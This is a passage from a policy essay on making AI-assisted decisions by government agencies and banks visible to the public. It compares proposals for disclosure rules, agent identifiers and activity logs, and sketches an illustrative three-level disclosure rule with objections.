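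The company's free-speech argument, that a duty to publish forces it to speak, may matter more. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the result depends on how strictly the appeal judges test the law. Under the strictest test, almost any disclosure duty could be at risk, including those in California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. If the company wins on free-speech grounds, states may have to rely more on confidential reports to regulators, though companies might challenge those too.

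### Confidential supervision or publicity

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies tell regulators more when regulators keep the information confidential. Aviation offers good evidence for this. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their own mistakes to a NASA program that removes names and identifying details before publishing the reports. They might not report these mistakes if their employers could identify them.

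This argument is weaker when reporting is compulsory, but a company can still meet its legal duty with a brief, guarded report. It is more likely to explain fully what happened if the regulator promises confidentiality. Confidentiality also keeps trading code from competitors and prevents a supervisor's concerns about a bank from starting a run on it.

Regulators can fail without the public noticing. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only from the Federal Reserve's review the following month. Publishing the warnings earlier might have pushed the bank to fix its problems, but it might also have made depositors withdraw their money sooner. Bernard Madoff's fraud involved no such trade-off. The SEC received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years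 but did not uncover the fraud, and his investors would have been much better off if they had seen the complaints.

A regulator can also become too close to the companies it supervises, become afraid of them, or use its power to reward some and punish others. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of the last of these. The accusation may be unfair, but the administration cannot rebut it while keeping its rules secret.

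Cofone and Strandburg treat officials and many companies as agents who are supposed to act for the public but have their own interests. A company that claims trade secrecy may be protecting an invention or hiding a bad system, and a regulator that accepts the claim may be saving itself work. They propose giving different information to affected people, the public and competitors, since each would use it differently. This is hard to arrange because competitors can read whatever is released to the public. It works best if a regulator or court sees the sensitive details and everyone else sees only the results.

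In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written around 2019, Katyal argues that because governments are slow to act on biased algorithms, the law should protect employees who expose them. Her example is Facebook job advertisements that employers could show only to men. Women could hardly complain about advertisements they never saw, but someone at the company could have. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but excludes their reports from public-records law, which leaves the state to decide what happens next.

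In the bank's case, confidentiality makes most sense for the model, the security details and other customers' files. It makes much less sense for the regulator's own conduct, such as how many lending systems it tested last year, how many failed, and what it did about the failures. Publishing this information would give rivals nothing to copy, and it would show when a regulator with strong powers to inspect companies' AI has not used them.

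## How a rule of default visibility for AI decisions could be built

An applicant who is denied both a city grant and a bank loan has to seek the reasons for each under different laws. A rule of default visibility would make the records of a whole class of decisions public unless the body that holds them shows a specific reason to withhold them. FOIA already presumes disclosure, but only after someone asks, and only for records that an agency has kept. A new rule for AI would have to require agencies to create and keep these records, and to publish part of them before anyone asks.

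### Whether a new rule is needed

The broadest case for a new rule comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they can't function without them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its laws, and those people can use their discretion or refuse an order. If AI systems take over this work, elections and oversight boards may survive but lose much of their power. Citizens can question human officials and hold them to account, but an AI system's decisions may be too complex for people to review, and any review may itself depend on AI.

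Kulveit and colleagues warn of a possible catastrophe, relying on theory and historical analogies, such as oil states that depend less on taxpayers and respond to them less. Their argument doesn't show that a city's grant software endangers democracy, but the humanities grants case supports their point about questioning officials. Lawyers in that case could at least question Justin Fox about his ChatGPT prompt. If an agent had chosen the criterion and sorted the grants by itself, they could have questioned only the person who started the agent, who might have known very little.

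One could reply that existing law is enough if agencies and courts apply it. Britain's information regulator already treats prompts written for work as information that the law covers, and Spain's supreme court ordered the release of BOSCO's code under an ordinary access law. In *AI Use by Government Must Be Part of the Public Record*, a proposal for Alberta, Canada, Nault notes that the province's law can already cover a contractor's records if a public body relied on them or has a right to inspect them.

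New procedures also have drawbacks. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of an American limit on air pollution, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo, a law professor, thinks that decades of such requirements have made government harder to understand, although they were meant to make it easier.

Defenders of existing law are mostly right about records that a public body holds. But access laws can't produce a log that nobody had to keep, and they don't apply to the bank. The strongest argument for a new rule is therefore that it would require records to be kept, and a legislature could do much of that by amending archives law.

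Caputo also believes that AI could make government easier to examine. Judges rarely have the expertise to tell whether an agency got the science right, so they check whether it followed the correct procedure. An AI system could translate technical records into plain language, find the assumptions a decision depends on, and answer a judge's questions about a huge file. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which arguably makes them more transparent than human agents.

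This seems right for decisions that apply fairly definite criteria to many cases, such as benefits decisions, which Caputo considers the most promising use. He is much more cautious about choices between competing values, because an agency could pass off a political choice as a technical result. The case for new duties still stands, since an AI system can only search a log that someone has kept. Caputo's view also doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues. If one AI system makes the decisions and another checks them, people need a check that depends on neither, such as reading a random sample themselves.

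### Three proposals compared

Any rule has to specify what triggers it, what agencies disclose and when, who may see the rest, who decides disputes, and what happens if an agency doesn't comply. The table compares how Nault, Caputo and Neumeister (2025) answer these questions. Neumeister wrote *Comment on artificial intelligence* for a Minnesota legislative commission. None of the three proposals has the force of law.

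| Choice | Nault (Alberta) | Neumeister (Minnesota) | Caputo (US federal agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any use of AI in public business, with extra duties for high-impact uses | AI that makes decisions about individuals | An AI system that the agency will rely on to make rules or decide cases |
| What the agency discloses | A register entry for significant uses and a fuller description of high-impact ones | What the system does, how it works, its data, and possible mistakes or bias | A dossier on the system's purpose, data, tests, changes and responsible officials |
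| When | Without waiting for a request | Within 30 days of first use | On adoption, and after any change that materially affects results |
| Who may see the rest | Anyone who asks, subject to existing exemptions | An independent auditor | Auditors and, if a court orders it, challengers' experts in confidence |
| Who decides disputes | The province's information commissioner | Not specified | The courts |
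| If the agency doesn't comply | The requester can ask the commissioner for a review | Penalties, and the agency must turn the system off | Judges review its decisions more skeptically |

Neumeister's trigger is simple, but the housing agency could easily avoid it by saying that its official made the decisions and the agent only ranked the applicants. Caputo would look at what officials actually do, such as how often they reject the system's recommendation and whether they approve cases faster than anyone could read them. Nault's trigger can't be avoided this way, but his duty to keep records applies only to "material" uses. If the official who typed the prompt decides what is material, the result will be much like that of the National Archives' memo.

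The 30-day deadline is too late for many decisions. The housing agency could rank all 600 applications, spend the money and only then tell the public that it had used AI. Notice before the first use would be better and would cost the agency nothing extra.

Caputo's most useful idea is the duty to give notice of material changes, because a new version of a model can change who gets a benefit even if the written rules stay the same. He would count a change as material if, for example, it moved approval rates by more than a threshold set in advance, changed which facts mattered, or affected some groups more than others. But his dossier mainly describes the system, so the applicant could read all of it and still not learn about the wrong building. Nault's proposal would preserve the individual prompts and outputs. A good rule needs both the dossier and these individual records.

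### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

It can be hard to tell which agent did what. An agent can start other agents, and a database may not distinguish its queries from those of any other program. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assess three remedies:

- agent identifiers, which show that an agent took part in an interaction and sometimes which one
- real-time monitoring, which flags bad behavior as it happens and need not store anything
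- activity logs, which record what went into and came out of the agent

An agent's identifier could point to an "agent card" listing the underlying system, the tools it can use, its goals and the people responsible for it. Both the company that runs the agent and the owners of those tools could keep logs. At the housing agency, the benefits database would then have its own record of the agent's queries, which would help if the vendor's log went missing.

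Chan and colleagues would collect more detail where the risk is higher. They would also vary access by the kind of record (totals, records without names, or identifiable records) and by the number of records. A researcher might get totals for everyone, while an investigator with a compelling reason might get one person's full file. Chan and colleagues don't call for adopting these measures immediately, partly because a log of an agent's work can reveal almost everything about its user. People can also evade the measures more easily by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

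*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the identifiers further, proposing one for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. It considers IDs most justified for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), services that deal only with agents could refuse any agent without an ID, which would encourage adoption without a law. But attackers could use the IDs to target particular agents and their users.

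The technology is spreading faster than any duty to use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that agent cards are part of version 1.0 of A2A, an agent communication protocol that the Linux Foundation released in March 2026. It also reports that Microsoft offers a service for managing agents' identities. The cards mainly help programs find and use one another's agents, so they don't have to contain the safety information that Chan and colleagues had in mind.

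Governments have mostly issued frameworks and drafts. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), Singapore's January 2026 framework requires each AI agent to have a verifiable identity and an audit trail showing who authorized it to act, though Singapore calls it a model framework, so it may not be legally binding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Chinese standards documents on agents' ID codes and identity management.

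In the United States, the federal standards agency, NIST, asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to link each action to a human authorization. The questions appeared in a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with comments due by April. The draft could lead to a practical guide for organizations that run agents, but it would not by itself create a duty to keep or publish logs.

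Commercial practice is still far from default visibility. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Most didn't disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They didn't test the agents, so some may have had safeguards that their developers never described.

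### An illustrative rule with three levels

The rule below is an illustration, not a published proposal. The idea of different levels of access comes from Chan and colleagues, and the notice of material changes comes from Caputo.

| Level | What it contains | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public decision notice | The system and its version, its role, the standing instructions, the responsible official, and yearly totals of approvals, refusals and changes by staff | Everyone | Before first use and after each material change, with the totals once a year |
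| Summary on request | One row per case in fixed columns, without names | Anyone who asks | Within 20 working days |
| Full log | Every prompt, output and action, with the documents the system read | An independent reviewer | After a complaint, or when the reviewer picks the case at random |

The rule applies when an AI system scores, ranks or decides cases that affect someone's income, home, job or legal status, or recommends how to decide them. It also applies to less serious decisions if one system handles more than 500 cases a year. That threshold is arbitrary, but a legislature has to set one. Decisions are still covered if an official gives the final approval. The rule covers sorting a thousand grant applications with one standard prompt, but not using AI to draft a letter.

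Each person affected by a decision gets a short notice that an AI system was used to make it, and can ask for the part of the log about them. The body that made the decision must keep the log for as long as it keeps the decision. If it wants to withhold anything, it must identify the passage and the harm it expects disclosure to cause. An information commissioner decides disputes, and either side can appeal to a court.

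If a decision has no log, anyone it went against can demand a new one that doesn't rely on the unlogged run. The agency must also report the number of missing logs in its next yearly notice. These rules give the agency a reason to keep its logs even when no one can prove bad faith. Turning the whole system off, as Neumeister suggests, would be excessive for one missing log but reasonable for hundreds.

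### The housing agency under the rule

Before the ranking, the housing agency publishes a notice saying that an agent will rank the applications and favor households with children. People can object to that policy in time, as they can under the French law. After the grants have gone out, a reporter asks for the summary and sees that in 30 rows, the code for the building on the application doesn't match the code for the building the agent looked up. The applicant who came 212th asks for her part of the log and finds the wrong inspection history in it. The reviewer has her case run again with the correct history, and the agency reconsiders her application.

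Several legal and practical obstacles would remain. The agency might claim that the scores are drafts, so the rule has to say that the deliberation exemption doesn't cover them or the standing instructions. The vendor might hold the reasoning text and claim its own instructions as trade secrets. The agency needs a contract that requires the vendor to deliver both, and the reviewer can read them in confidence. The reviewer can't rerun the case if the vendor has retired the model. A small city may lack staff who can set up the summary table, but a state could supply a standard one.

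### A bank's lending policy under the rule

Suppose the bank's AI system judges individual applicants and also proposes monthly changes to the lending policy, such as a higher income requirement for home-repair loans in districts with old houses, which a committee approves. One such change could affect thousands of people, so the rule should treat the policy itself as a decision. The public notice would describe the system's role, the kinds of data it uses, and the bank's refusal rates by district.

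Publishing lending data has a good precedent in the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which requires many American lenders to report data on mortgage lending. Today's public files have a row for each application, without the applicant's name. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used an early form of this data to show that banks lent far less in Black neighborhoods than in white ones with similar incomes. The data could not prove why, but reporters and regulators then knew what to investigate.

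The obstacles are larger for the bank than for the housing agency. A legislature would need to pass a separate statute, and an American bank might argue that a duty to publish violates its freedom of speech, as xAI argues about disclosing training data. The bank's exact income requirements are also commercially valuable, because a rival could use them to lure away its best customers.

The bank could therefore reasonably withhold current cutoffs from the public and show them to the reviewer, who would probably work for the financial regulator. The statute would then have to let the reviewer publish findings, because FOIA's exemption for bank examinations could otherwise keep them secret. The applicant would get her own reasons and data, but the public would learn less about the bank than about the housing agency.

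### Four objections

Officials may switch to tools that leave no log, as some already use personal chatbot accounts for work. In Britain, the information regulator ruled in 2012 that the access law covered official business in a private email account used by the education secretary, Michael Gove. The ruling settled the law but could not recover anything that officials had already deleted. There is weaker evidence that access laws make officials less frank. A House of Commons committee that reviewed Britain's act in 2012 heard such claims but could not conclude with any certainty that they were true.

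The illustrative rule discourages evasion when the result is a decision about a person, because she is entitled to a new decision if the log is missing. An AI agent that needs access to government databases is also hard to hide. But the rule can't catch an official who asks a chatbot for advice on her own phone and doesn't disclose it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people have more reason to get around limits on AI when they lose more by following them. Agencies should therefore make the logged tool at least as good as the free chatbot.

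Applicants may also game a system once they know its rules. Colombia, for example, used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programs. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that suspiciously many households began to score just below the cutoff at about the time local officials received the formula. Their findings suggest that some officials helped with the cheating, so hiding the formula only from the public would not have prevented it. Data on the scores also revealed the cheating. The housing agency should publish its criteria, verify the facts that applicants could exaggerate, and check whether unusually many scores fall just above 70.

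The strongest objection to publishing anything about individual cases is that it could leak personal data. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that accidentally included the surnames and initials of almost all its officers and staff. Removing names may not be enough. In 2014 New York City released data on about 173 million taxi trips and disguised the taxis' license numbers with a standard formula, which a programmer quickly reversed.

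The summary should therefore use random codes that nobody can calculate from an address, and software should export only the approved columns. In a small town, a row about a leaking roof and four children might identify a family without any name or address. The agency would have to merge or remove such details, even though that would make the summary less useful. Nobody outside the review should receive another person's full log.

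The rule may also cost more than it is worth. FOIA is already expensive, and nobody has a good measure of its benefits. Caputo offers a sensible test: whether the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what it oversees. He accepts that his own proposal fails if cost grows as fast as complexity. Sampling is one reason for optimism, because a random sample of 60 is about as likely to reveal a common error among 60,000 cases as among 600. But the work of handling complaints and redacting records will probably grow with the number of cases. A legislature could try the rule in a few agencies for two years and publish the hours spent, the errors found and the decisions changed.

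Governments may also worry about losing public trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficiency gains increased trust in government but made people feel less in control. When the descriptions stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. They didn't test whether a right to see the log would restore either. A government that expects this reaction will be tempted to keep its notices vague, so the law should specify what they must contain.
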